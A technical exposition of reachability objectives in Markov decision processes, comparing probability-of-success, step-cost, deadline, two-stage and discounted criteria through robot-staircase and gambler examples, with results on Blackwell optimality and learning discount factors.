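In 1967, David Blackwell showed how to test whether a policy is optimal without knowing V∗. When all rewards are non-negative, a policy is optimal exactly when its own value function solves the optimality equation. For reachability, this follows from the least-solution property. V^π cannot exceed V∗ because V∗ is the highest value any policy can achieve, and if V^π solves the equation, it cannot be below V∗ either. "Always wait" fails the test because its value at the start state is 0, while max(0.9, 0.99, 0) is 0.99. "Always direct" fails because its value there is 0.9, while max(0.9, 0.99, 0.9) is 0.99. "Always detour" passes.

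Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, applies Blackwell's test to a gambler who wins each bet with probability p and wants to reach a fortune of N. The gambler must stake at least one unit each time, so every run ends in ruin or success. Ross shows that if p is at least 1/2, it is best to stake exactly one unit. With p = 0.6, a fortune of 5 and a goal of 10, staking one unit at a time succeeds with probability about 0.88, while staking everything succeeds with probability 0.6. If the gambler could stake zero, sitting out forever would be a greedy policy that never reaches the goal.

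### Why minimising has no such trap

Suppose the target set is a failure, and the agent wants the lowest possible probability of reaching it. Let W(s) be that probability. W is the least non-negative solution of the same equation with a minimum in place of the maximum. If a policy always takes an action that attains the minimum, the average of W stays constant along its runs. Since W is 1 in the target and at least 0 elsewhere,

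W(s) = E[W(sₜ)] ≥ P(τ ≤ t) for every t.

Letting t grow shows that the policy reaches the failure with probability at most W(s), so it is optimal. A maximising agent does worse than it could if it keeps a high value without ever reaching the target, but for a minimising agent the same behaviour only means that the failure never happens.

For a robot whose only goal is to avoid falling down the stairs, the target set is the bottom of the stairs, and the start state's equation is W = min(0.1, 0.01, W). Every number from 0 to 0.01 solves it, so the agent must still find the least solution, which is 0. Greedy choice then means waiting forever, which is correct because a robot that never moves never falls. Minimising the probability of falling is a different problem from maximising the probability of reaching the charger. The two agree only if every run ends either at the charger or at the bottom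 of the stairs.

Ross proves Ralph Strauch's general result for all problems of minimising non-negative costs. He also shows that Blackwell's test fails for these problems. In his counterexample, an agent can stay in a state at cost 0 or leave at cost 1. The cost function of always leaving solves the optimality equation, although staying has a lower cost. "Always detour" is a similar counterexample for the robot that is avoiding a fall. Its probability of falling, 0.01, solves the optimality equation because min(0.1, 0.01, 0.01) = 0.01, but waiting reduces the probability to 0.

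### When no policy is optimal

In a finite MDP, at least one greedy policy is optimal. In an MDP with infinitely many states, every greedy policy may be as bad as possible. The climb-or-jump example shows this if we replace climbing with waiting. Ross attributes a version of the example to Strauch. Suppose the robot studies the stairs while it waits, so that after waiting n steps it can cross with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1). The state must include n, so there are infinitely many states.

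V∗ is 1 in every waiting state because the robot can always wait longer before crossing. Waiting has value 1 and crossing has value 1 − 1/(n + 1), so the only greedy policy is to wait forever, which succeeds with probability 0. Any other policy might cross, and it loses value if it does. No policy therefore satisfies both of Dubins and Savage's conditions, so no policy is optimal.

This MDP has no end component among the waiting states, because the robot never returns to the same n. The theorem for MDPs without end components fails here because its proof assumes finitely many states. With infinitely many states, a run can go on forever without settling in an end component.

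Brožek describes a classical version of the example in which every random step is a fair coin toss and every state has at most two successors, so the example does not depend on having infinitely many different probabilities. An agent that leaves a ladder at rung i tosses up to i coins and succeeds if any of them lands heads, so its probability of success is 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. Brožek proves that an optimal policy exists whenever, for each positive number ε, only finitely many different state values are at least ε. The ladder violates this condition because infinitely many of its values lie close to 1. A minimising agent, by contrast, has an optimal policy in any MDP with finitely many actions in each state, even when there are infinitely many states.

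Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017), in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, separate states where some policy succeeds with probability 1 from states where policies only come arbitrarily close to 1. Finite MDPs have no states of the second kind, but the robot's waiting states are all of that kind. If an MDP with countably many states has an optimal policy, it also has one that is memoryless and deterministic, a result that *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) credits to Ornstein.

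A limit on waiting restores an optimal policy. If the robot may wait at most 1,000 steps, its best policy is to wait all 1,000 and then cross, which succeeds with probability 1 − 1/1001. A limit of 1,001 steps would raise that probability slightly.

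## Why path length does not matter, and criteria that make it matter

In the staircase example, a robot that waits for 1,000 steps and then takes the detour arrives with probability 0.99, and so does a robot that takes the detour at once. Both are optimal. The value of a policy is the probability that its hitting time τ is finite, which we can split by time of arrival:

V^π(s) = P(τ < ∞) = P(τ = 0) + P(τ = 1) + P(τ = 2) + …

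Every arrival time has weight 1 in this sum. Moving probability from one finite time to another leaves the sum unchanged, so two policies that reach the target with the same probability have the same value, even if one takes a million times as long. The sum changes only when probability moves between the finite times and τ = ∞.

Value is independent of path length only if the reward for arriving is the same at every step. Suppose that arriving at step k earns wₖ. A robot that waits n steps and then takes the direct route has a value of 0.9 × wₙ₊₁, which is the same for every n only if w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are all equal. A discount factor, for example, makes these rewards shrink as k grows.

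Because path length does not matter, a policy can maximize the probability of reaching the target and still be very slow. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) measures this in Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. The paper uses Storm, a program that computes the highest probability of reaching a target and a policy that attains it. On one grid, Storm's policy took 345 steps on average when it succeeded, while another policy with the same probability of success took 34. Storm's policy kept the robot circling in a safe area of 18 cells until it happened to slip out. The paper also tests 100 random grids of 10 by 10 cells. Storm's policy took at least ten times as long as the fastest optimal policy on 69 of them, and at least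 a thousand times as long on 23. On one grid, where the best chance of success was 0.91, Storm's policy averaged about 149,000 steps and the fastest optimal policy averaged 13.

### When short paths win anyway

An agent that is indifferent to path length will still choose a shorter path if that path is more likely to succeed. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a path of n steps succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.95 for 5 steps and 0.61 for 50.

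Suppose every step of the robot's detour carried this risk, not just the first. The six-step detour would then succeed with probability 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94, which is still better than 0.9 for "direct". A ten-step detour would also be better, at 0.904, but an eleven-step detour would be worse, at 0.895. If waiting carried the same risk, its value would be 0.99 × V∗(start), so it would no longer tie with the best action and the robot would leave at once.

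Extra steps can also reduce risk. The shortest path across the Frozen Lake grid takes ten moves, but it passes a hole that the robot might slip into. Beside the hole, the best policy moves the robot up a cell and back, since neither move can make it slip in, and repeats this until the ice carries the robot sideways past the hole.

### The gambler's problem

In the gambler's problem, changing the coin's odds can switch the best policy from playing the shortest game to playing a very long one. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (2019) traces the problem to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. In the formulation that *RL value iteration* reproduces, a gambler wants to reach 100 units and stakes a whole number of them on each coin flip. The stake can't exceed the gambler's capital or the amount still needed. The gambler wins the stake on heads and loses it on tails.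 The only reward is 1 for reaching 100, so the value of each level of capital is the probability of reaching 100 from there.

Let p be the probability of heads, and let the gambler start with 50. A stake of b changes the expected capital by pb − (1 − p)b = (2p − 1)b. If the gambler plays until the capital is 0 or 100, and B is the total of all the stakes, then the expected final capital is

100 × V = 50 + (2p − 1) × E[B],

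where V is the probability of reaching 100.

With p = 0.4, this gives V = 0.5 − 0.002 × E[B], so the gambler should stake as little as possible in total. The capital has to move by 50 before the game ends, so B is at least 50 in every game and V is at most 0.4. Staking everything on the first flip attains this bound. Stopping early with money left can't help, because the gambler could still win by betting it. The shortest possible game is therefore optimal, but only because it gives the best odds.

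With p = 0.6, V = 0.5 + 0.002 × E[B], so the gambler should stake as much as possible in total. Staking everything at once still gives B = 50, and V is only 0.6. To find V for stakes of one unit, note that the average of (2/3)^capital stays constant from flip to flip, because 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1. Its starting value, (2/3)⁵⁰, must therefore equal V × (2/3)¹⁰⁰ + (1 − V), and solving for V gives

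V = 1 / (1 + (2/3)⁵⁰).

The gambler fails about once in 640 million games. Since V is almost exactly 1, E[B] is almost exactly 250, so a gambler who bets one unit on each flip plays about 250 flips per game on average.

The table compares gamblers who stake the same amount on every flip. The 0.4 coin and the 0.6 coin give the same expected number of flips, because swapping heads and tails turns one game into the other.

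| Stake | Success, 0.4 coin | Success, 0.6 coin | Expected flips, either coin | Expected flips, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.884 | 19 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.983 | 48 | 100 |
| 1 | about 0 | about 1 | 250 | 2,500 |

With a fair coin, 2p − 1 is 0 and V is 0.5 for every gambler who plays to the end, whether the game takes one flip or an average of 2,500.

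The 0.4 coin also produces ties. With a capital of 51, staking 49 and staking 1 both lead to success with probability 0.403 if the gambler plays optimally afterwards. Staking 49 ends the game immediately with probability 0.4, while staking 1 can't end it on that flip. The textbook version also allows a stake of 0, which leaves the capital unchanged.

### Stochastic shortest paths

Planners who care about path length usually pose a stochastic shortest path problem instead. In Bertsekas and Yu's formulation, each action has a cost, the target is absorbing and cost-free, and the agent minimises the expected total cost of reaching the target. If every step costs 1, the agent minimises the expected hitting time E[τ].

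A policy is proper if it reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. The classical theory assumes that a proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state. Under these conditions, the optimality equation has exactly one solution, value iteration finds it from any starting values, and some proper policy is optimal. A positive cost for delay removes the false solutions. In a one-state example where staying is free and moving to the target costs b, the equation is J = min(J, b). If staying instead has a positive cost a, the equation becomes J = min(a + J, b), and its only solution is b.

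Chang and Bansal give two small examples that separate the stochastic shortest path problem from reachability. In the first, one action reaches the target with probability 1/2 and another with probability 3/4, and both otherwise end in a dead end. The highest probability of reaching the target is 3/4, but no policy is proper, so the stochastic shortest path problem isn't defined. In the second, one action reaches the target in a single step and another reaches it through a chain of k intermediate states, both with certainty. Both actions are optimal for reachability, but a planner that minimises steps always chooses the first, which takes 1 step instead of k + 1.

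Both of the robot's routes can end at the bottom of the stairs. As in the first example, E[τ] is therefore infinite for every policy, and minimising it does not favour either route.

Maximising the probability of reaching the goal avoids this difficulty and needs no costs. In *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues give the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. A planner who minimised cost would have to assign a cost to every movement of the control rods and a penalty to a failed shutdown, and both are hard to estimate. Without these costs, however, a plan can insert and raise the rods any number of times and still count as optimal, provided the shutdown eventually succeeds.

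They also define a broader class of problems that allows costs, rewards and zero-cost loops, and choose the best policy only from proper policies, which reach the goal with probability 1. Without that restriction, staying in a zero-cost loop would be better than reaching the goal at a cost. The method therefore needs a proper policy to exist, so it can't rank the robot's routes by cost.

### Trading probability against steps

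Several criteria use both the probability of arriving and the length of the journey, and they rank the robot's routes differently. The table gives each route's score under each criterion.

| Criterion | Direct | Detour | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability of arriving | 0.9 | 0.99 | detour, now or later |
| reward of 1, minus 0.02 per step | 0.88 | 0.871 | direct |
| probability first, then steps on successful runs | 0.9, 1 step | 0.99, 6 steps | detour, now |
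| steps on successful runs only | 1 | 6 | direct |
| probability of arriving within 5 steps | 0.9 | 0 | direct |

The simplest way to make path length matter is to subtract a penalty c for every step until the robot reaches the target or the dead end. As in the earlier calculation, "direct" is then worth 0.9 − c and "detour" 0.99 − 5.95c, so the robot prefers "direct" once c exceeds 1/55, or about 1.8% of the reward. At that threshold, each step saved is worth 1/55 of a successful arrival. The designer has to choose c before knowing which policies it will favour.

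With the 0.6 coin, a penalty of 0.01 per flip is enough to make one-unit stakes the worst in the gambler's table. Their value, the probability of winning minus the expected total penalty, is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Staking everything is worth 0.59, and the best constant stake in the table is 10, which is worth 0.884 − 0.192 ≈ 0.69.

A step cost can also make failure attractive, because the cost stops accumulating once the robot fails. Suppose the robot can only take the detour or throw itself down the stairs in one step. The fall has value −c, so the robot prefers it when 4.95c > 0.99, or c > 0.2. Continuing to apply the step cost in the dead end would remove this incentive, but both routes would then have infinite expected cost.

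### Probability first, cost second

Ranking reaching the goal above path cost avoids having to choose an exchange rate between them. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) first finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then picks from these the one with the lowest average cost on successful runs.

In his example, the agent has four actions at the start. The first two have the same possible paths and reach the goal with probability 0.95, but the first costs 1 and the second costs 2. The third has a cost of −1 and reaches the goal with probability only 0.05. The fourth leaves the agent where it is. Minimising expected cost over all runs selects the third action, with a cost of −0.9 against 1.1 and 2.1 for the first two. The two-stage criterion first discards the third and fourth actions, then compares costs on successful runs.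 These are 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 for the first action and 1.95/0.95 ≈ 2.05 for the second (the paper misprints this as 1.85), so it selects the first action.

Counting the cost of failed runs can distort a planner's choice even between routes that are equally likely to succeed. Teichteil-Königsbuch tested this on a grid with two such routes to the goal. One had a lower cost on successful runs but a higher cost after a failure. Two standard planners that minimised discounted cost over all runs achieved the highest probability of reaching the goal, but their average cost on successful runs was far above the minimum.

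Busatto-Gaston and colleagues solve the two-stage problem for step counts by turning the second stage into an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. They first compute V∗ and delete every action that is not best-valued, along with all states of value 0. They then change the remaining transition probabilities to

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × V∗(s′) / V∗(s).

The new transition probabilities sum to 1 because the average of V∗(s′) under a best-valued action is V∗(s). The ratios cancel along any path to the target, leaving the path's original probability divided by V∗ at the start. A policy that uses only the remaining actions therefore reaches the target in the new MDP with probability V^π(s) / V∗(s). This is 1 exactly when the policy is optimal in the original MDP, so the new MDP has a proper policy, and minimising the expected number of steps is well defined.

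In the robot's case, "direct" disappears because it is worth only 0.9. "Detour" now leads to corridor 1 with probability 0.99 × 1/0.99 = 1, and "wait" still leads back to the start. If D is the lowest expected number of steps from the start, then

D = min(1 + D, 6),

and the only solution is 6. The second stage therefore also breaks the tie between "wait" and "detour". This relies on every step having a positive cost, which Teichteil-Königsbuch's optimality equations also require, since a free "wait" would tie again. Both stages take polynomial time, and existing model checkers can carry them out.

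The two-stage criterion does not allow a lower probability of success in exchange for a shorter path. A gambler with the 0.6 coin who stakes two units at a time fails in about one game in 25,000 and needs about 125 flips. Staking one unit at a time removes almost all of that risk but doubles the length of the game, and the criterion requires it. A small change in the probabilities can also cause a large change in behaviour. If "direct" succeeded with probability 0.9899, the robot would take the six-step detour, and at 0.9901 it would take the single step.

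### Cost on successful runs alone

Dropping the first stage leaves only the average cost given that the run succeeds. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) studies how to find the highest such average. This could be a program's worst-case expected running time, given that it stops, or how much energy a system might use, given that it finishes its jobs.

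The minimum is a poor rule for choosing actions because it ignores the probability of success. "Direct" takes one step whenever it succeeds, so the robot would prefer it to the detour even if "direct" succeeded only once in a thousand attempts. Failing can also improve the score, because only successful runs count. Suppose the corridor is blocked half the time, and going round the blockage makes the journey 100 steps instead of 6. A robot that always carries on takes 53 steps on average. If it deliberately falls down the stairs whenever it finds the corridor blocked, its average over successful runs is 6.

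Maximising the conditional average is also hard to compute, because the best action in a state can depend on rewards that the agent can no longer collect. In an example by Baier and colleagues, a fair coin decides between two branches. One leads to the goal with a reward of r. In the other, the agent can go to the goal for nothing or gamble, and each gamble earns 1 and lets it continue with probability 1/2, or fails for good. If the agent plans to gamble n times and then go to the goal, its average reward on successful runs is

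r + (n − r) / (2ⁿ + 1).

The best n is r + 2. An agent in the second branch should gamble twice if r is 0 and three times if r is 1, even though r belongs to the branch it did not enter. A larger r raises the average from the other branch, so a success in the second branch must bring a larger reward to improve the overall average.

The agent must also keep track of how many times it has gambled, so no memoryless policy is optimal. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether the highest conditional average exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their algorithm for finding an optimal policy takes exponential time.

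### A limit on the number of steps

A deadline makes time matter while keeping the value a probability. The agent maximises the probability of reaching the target within h steps, and this maximum is the state's value after h rounds of the iteration from below. For the robot, the maximum is 0.9 for deadlines of 1 to 5 steps and 0.99 for longer ones.

Minimising the expected path length and ensuring a short path with high probability are different aims, and *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) treats them as separate problems. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, and another takes 1 step with probability 0.9 and 61 steps otherwise. The second averages 7 steps, but only the first is certain to arrive within 10.

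The best action now depends on the number of steps left. With seven steps left, the robot can wait once and still have time for the detour, so "wait" ties with "detour". With six left, it must take the detour immediately. A robot that always takes a best-valued action for the time remaining may wait until it has no spare steps, but it can't wait forever, so it avoids the trap described in the previous section.

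*C-Learning* (Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, 2021) trains agents on the probability of reaching a goal within a deadline, for many goals and deadlines at once. In one example, a mouse must get past a cat to reach its goal, and shorter paths carry a higher risk of being eaten. The mouse takes a fast, risky path when the deadline is short and a slow, safe one when it is long, so the user can choose between speed and reliability after training. The paper also notes that a longer deadline can lower the probability of success under a suboptimal policy, which might avoid the goal when it has plenty of time.

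Under a deadline of h steps, every arrival by step h counts the same and any later arrival counts for nothing. With a limit of five steps, the robot accepts a 10% risk of falling because the detour would take one step too many. A gambler who may flip the 0.6 coin only three times can reach the goal with probability at most 0.648, by staking 25 on each of the first two flips and 50 on the third if it is needed. The planner must also store values and actions for every number of steps left, whereas a memoryless policy needs only one action per state.

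Naderian and colleagues derive the deadline from a safety threshold α between 0 and 1. They find the highest probability of success over all the deadlines under consideration, then choose the shortest deadline whose probability is at least α times that value. The robot's highest probability is 0.99. With α = 0.9, the required probability is 0.891, so the deadline is one step and the robot goes direct. With α = 0.95, the required probability is 0.9405, so the deadline is six steps and the robot takes the detour. The robot switches to the detour when α exceeds 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.909.

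## What a discount factor changes

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a discounted return, and this also makes the length of a path matter. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor γ below 1, the value of a policy is

V_γ^π(s) = E[γ^τ] = P(τ = 0) + γP(τ = 1) + γ²P(τ = 2) + …,

where γ^τ counts as 0 on runs that never arrive. The later the arrival, the less it counts.

For the robot on the staircase, "direct" has value 0.9γ and "detour" has value 0.99γ⁶. The two are equal when γ⁵ = 0.9/0.99, or γ ≈ 0.981. Below that threshold "direct" is better, and above it "detour" is better.

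| Discount factor | Direct | Detour | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.526 | direct |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.728 | direct |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.932 | detour |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.984 | detour |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | detour, now or later |

The threshold depends on the MDP. Suppose one route succeeds with probability p in n steps, and a safer but longer route succeeds with probability p′ in n′ steps. The safer route has the higher discounted value when γ exceeds (p/p′) raised to the power 1/(n′ − n). If the detour took 1,000 steps instead of six, the threshold would be about 0.9999. If it still took six steps but "direct" succeeded with probability 0.9899, the threshold would be about 0.99998.

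A discount factor of 0.99 can therefore be far too low. If the gambler with the 0.6 coin stakes one unit at a time, they are almost certain to turn 50 units into 100, but need about 250 flips. At γ = 0.99 this policy has a value of about 0.10, while staking everything on one flip has a value of 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594.

Discounting removes the trap of waiting forever. Waiting one step and then acting optimally is worth γ times the value of acting optimally at once, so "wait" no longer ties with the best action. The start state's equation becomes V = max(0.9γ, 0.99γ⁶, γV), which has one solution. Unlike step costs, discounting never makes a quick failure better than a long journey to the target, because a failed run is worth 0 and any arrival, however late, is worth more than 0.

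### The limit as the discount factor approaches 1

The highest discounted value converges to the highest probability of reaching the target as γ approaches 1. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues prove this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) for a measure of how much an agent disturbs its surroundings. The earlier proof that one fixed action per state is enough used the same limit for a fixed policy, where E[γ^τ] approaches P(τ < ∞).

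The maximum over policies needs a further argument, because the best policy can change with γ. Let V_γ(s) be the highest discounted value. It is at most V∗(s), because γ^τ never exceeds 1, and at least the discounted value of a policy that maximises the probability of arriving. That policy's discounted value converges to V∗(s) as γ → 1, so V_γ(s) does too.

The same comparison gives a rate of convergence as γ approaches 1. Since 1 − γᵏ is at most k(1 − γ), the gap between V∗ and V_γ is at most (1 − γ) × the probability of arriving × the average arrival time of successful runs, both under a policy that maximises that probability. For the robot at γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.01 × 0.99 × 6 = 0.0594, and the true gap is 0.058.

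Convergence of the values does not determine which policy is best at a given γ. In a finite MDP, the discounted value of each memoryless deterministic policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions are either identical or cross finitely many times, and there are finitely many policies, so the ranking of the policies stops changing beyond some γ below 1.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Blackwell showed in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy (recounted in Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*). Smallwood showed in 1966 that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. The robot's problem has two such intervals, which meet at γ = 0.981.

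With infinitely many states, the optimal policy may keep changing as γ approaches 1. The robot that studies the stairs while it waits can cross with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1) after n steps, so waiting n steps and then crossing is worth γⁿ⁺¹ × (1 − 1/(n + 1)). It is best to wait 9 or 10 steps at γ = 0.99, and 99 or 100 steps at γ = 0.9999. Every discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy, but no single policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The optimal values still converge to V∗, which is 1.

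### Success first, then speed

Blackwell optimal policies have a simple description when the only reward is for success. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026) derived it in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* while looking for a way to shorten language models' reasoning. Their theorem covers MDPs in which every run ends by a fixed step and earns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

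Let p be a policy's probability of success and L the average arrival time of its successful runs. Expanding γ^τ around γ = 1 gives

V_γ = p(1 − (1 − γ)L) + R.

If no run arrives later than step N, the error R is at most ½N(N − 1)(1 − γ)² for every policy. Ayoub and colleagues number steps from 1, so their formula has L − 1 in place of L. For the detour at γ = 0.99, the main term is 0.99 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.9306, and the true value is 0.9321.

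As γ approaches 1, the difference in p between two policies stays fixed while the other terms shrink to 0, so the policy with the higher p eventually has the higher value. If both have the same p, the policy with the smaller L eventually has the higher value because of the next term. Every Blackwell optimal policy therefore maximises the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest successful runs on average. The two-stage criterion of Teichteil-Königsbuch gives the same ordering when every step has cost 1.

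Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three policies. Two always succeed, at step 2 or step 3, but differ in how likely they are to need step 3. The third either succeeds at step 1 or fails. The table adds specific probabilities to their example. The first two policies need step 3 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the third succeeds with probability 0.9.

| Policy | Probability of success | Average arrival step | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
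|---|---|---|---|---|
| usually 2 steps | 1 | 2.2 | 0.893 | 0.794 |
| usually 3 steps | 1 | 2.8 | 0.866 | 0.745 |
| gamble | 0.9 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.810 |

Without discounting, the two reliable policies tie. A discount factor between about 0.915 and 1 ranks the faster one first, but below that range the gamble beats both. Ayoub and colleagues prove that the lower end of the range always lies between the gamble's probability of success and 1.

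A policy can meet both conditions of the theorem without being Blackwell optimal. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and has two programs. The first takes 6 steps from either room, and the second takes 1 step from one room and 11 from the other. Both always succeed and average 6 steps. At γ = 0.9, the first has a value of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 and the second (0.9 + 0.9¹¹)/2 ≈ 0.607. The second is better for every γ between 0 and 1, because each extra step of delay reduces the value by less than the step before it. This pair is a counterexample to a corollary in the paper that equates the Blackwell optimal policies with the shortest successful ones.

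A Blackwell optimal policy may also not exist if there are infinitely many policies. Ayoub and colleagues assume finitely many policies, states, actions and steps. Suppose instead that a robot's program has a single setting x, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The robot fails with probability x², and when it succeeds it takes 1 step with probability x and 6 steps otherwise. The best setting is x = 0 at γ = 1, but about 0.026 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.0025 at γ = 0.999. For γ just below 1, the best x is always positive, because a small increase from 0 gains more from speed than it loses from failures. But the best x shrinks toward 0 as γ approaches 1, so no single setting is Blackwell optimal.

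This matters in practice because learning algorithms often train randomized policies whose probabilities vary continuously. Ayoub and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the theorem to the deterministic policy that always takes the trained policy's most probable action. With finitely many states and steps, there are only finitely many such deterministic policies.

### Why no discount factor works for every MDP

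In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove a result that seems to contradict the existence of good discount factors. They consider translations that turn the states, the actions and the target into a reward function and a discount factor without using the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learner does not know. They show that no such translation guarantees that, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that maximises the discounted reward also maximises the probability of reaching the target.

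With the usual reward of 1 on arrival, discounting can favor a route that is less likely to reach the goal. Suppose a robot can take a short cut that reaches its station in one step with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends in a dead end. It can also drive to a gate in one step and wait there. At each step of waiting, the gate opens with probability q > 0 and lets the robot straight through to the station. The gate eventually opens with probability 1, so it is the better route for reachability. Its discounted value is γ × qγ / (1 − (1 − q)γ), which exceeds the short cut's 0.99γ only if γ is above 99/(99 + q).

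| Probability that the gate opens at each step | Average wait in steps | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99899 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.999899 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9999899 |

Whatever discount factor the designer picks, a slow enough gate makes the robot take the short cut.

The proof by Alur and colleagues extends this to all reward functions, including those that depend on the whole history of the run. It starts with a short cut that always succeeds and a gate that never opens. The short cut is the only route to the station, so a correct reward function must give it a higher return than the gate, by some margin. Since γ is below 1, all the discounted rewards after some step t add up to less than a fraction of that margin.

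Now suppose that at each step the gate opens with a probability so small that it almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps, and that the short cut fails with a very small probability. The discounted returns hardly change, so the short cut's is still higher. But the probability of reaching the station has risen from 0 to 1 for the gate and fallen slightly below 1 for the short cut, so maximising the discounted return now gives the wrong route.

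The two results are consistent. For any finite MDP with known probabilities, some discount factor below 1 is high enough that an optimal policy for the discounted objective also maximizes the probability of reaching the target, but no single discount factor is high enough for every choice of probabilities. A planner with a complete model can therefore use discounting safely, while a learner has to choose γ before it knows how high γ must be.

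*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the level above which every discounted optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, and derives an upper bound on it for any finite MDP. Ayoub and colleagues adapt the argument to their setting and give a formula that uses the number of states, the size of the rewards and a whole number m such that every transition probability is a multiple of 1/m. A learner that knew m could compute a safe discount factor without knowing the probabilities themselves.

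The bound is too loose to use directly, though. For the staircase, with eight states and m = 100, any γ above 0.981 works, but the formula guarantees only values within about 10⁻⁶¹² of 1, which double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish from 1. In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues instead lower γ until training accuracy starts to fall.

### Temporal-logic goals and rising discount factors

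Designers face the same problem with more complicated goals. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on whole runs, such as "always avoid the stairs and eventually reach the charger", and the agent maximises the probability that its run meets the condition. Many methods turn the condition into discounted rewards and then apply a standard learning algorithm. Alur and colleagues observe that some of these methods are proven correct for some value of a parameter, such as the discount factor, but provide no way to compute that value. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) explains that choosing a suitable factor requires knowing the transition probabilities exactly.

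A learner can raise the discount factor over time instead of committing to one value. In round k, the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* runs a discounted learning algorithm with γ = 1 − 1/k to find a policy whose value is within 1/k of the best, allowing a failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities add up to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is finite, and with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

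If the robot used this method with a reward of 1 on arrival, γ would exceed 0.981 in round 53. From round 65 on, the detour's lead over "direct" would be larger than the permitted error of 1/k, so every successful round that returned one of the three memoryless deterministic policies would return the detour.

The robot could not know that round 65 was the decisive one, because that number depends on the probabilities it is trying to learn. If the gate in the other example opened with probability 0.001, γ would not reach the required level until about round 99,000. Still, a learner can hope for little more than convergence in the limit here, because Alur and colleagues also prove that no algorithm for reachability can have a PAC guarantee when the transition probabilities are completely unknown.

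### Discounting as a chance of stopping

The discounted value is the probability of reaching the target in a modified MDP where, before every step, the run stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. A run that would have arrived at step k survives long enough with probability γᵏ, so E[γ^τ] is the probability of reaching the target before the run stops. Chatterjee and colleagues express this with a random stopping time that is independent of the process and equals n with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ. The discounted value is then the probability that the agent arrives no later than that time. On average, a run gets through 19 steps before it stops when γ = 0.95 and 99 when γ = 0.99.

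In this MDP every action outside the target can lead to a dead end, so the non-terminal states contain no end components. The earlier theorem for such MDPs implies that the optimality equation has a unique solution and that every greedy policy is optimal. Every run also ends within 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Chang and Bansal's convergence bound therefore implies that each round of iteration multiplies the error by at most γ.

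Some environments do stop at random. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of someone switching off a robot, an engine failing in bad weather and an organism dying. If the robot's battery failed with probability 0.05 at every step, γ = 0.95 would describe the situation correctly and "direct" would be the right choice. If the battery is reliable, the same discount factor makes the robot accept a 10% risk of falling to guard against a battery failure that won't happen.

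Dewanto and Gallagher also point out that a constant γ is inaccurate when the chance of termination depends on the state or action, as when a battery drains faster in the corridor. The modeller can then include the risk in the transition probabilities and leave γ at 1.

### From discounted rewards to a target

Random stopping also explains the earlier construction from ICLR Blogposts, which turns any discounted problem into a reachability problem. When a run stops, it moves to the success state with probability r, the rescaled reward for its last action, and otherwise to the failure state.

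Take a task that pays 0.7 at every step, with γ = 0.9. At each step the run continues with probability 0.9, succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and fails with probability 0.03. The probability of ever succeeding is

0.07 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.07 / 0.1 = 0.7.

The discounted return of the original task is 0.7/0.1 = 7, and multiplying it by 1 − γ also gives 0.7. This is expected because every run eventually stops, with a 70% chance of ending in the success state.

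A learner can carry out this construction without knowing any transition probabilities, because it takes the next state from the original simulator and tosses the extra coins itself. It can therefore translate rewards into reachability, but not reachability into discounted rewards.

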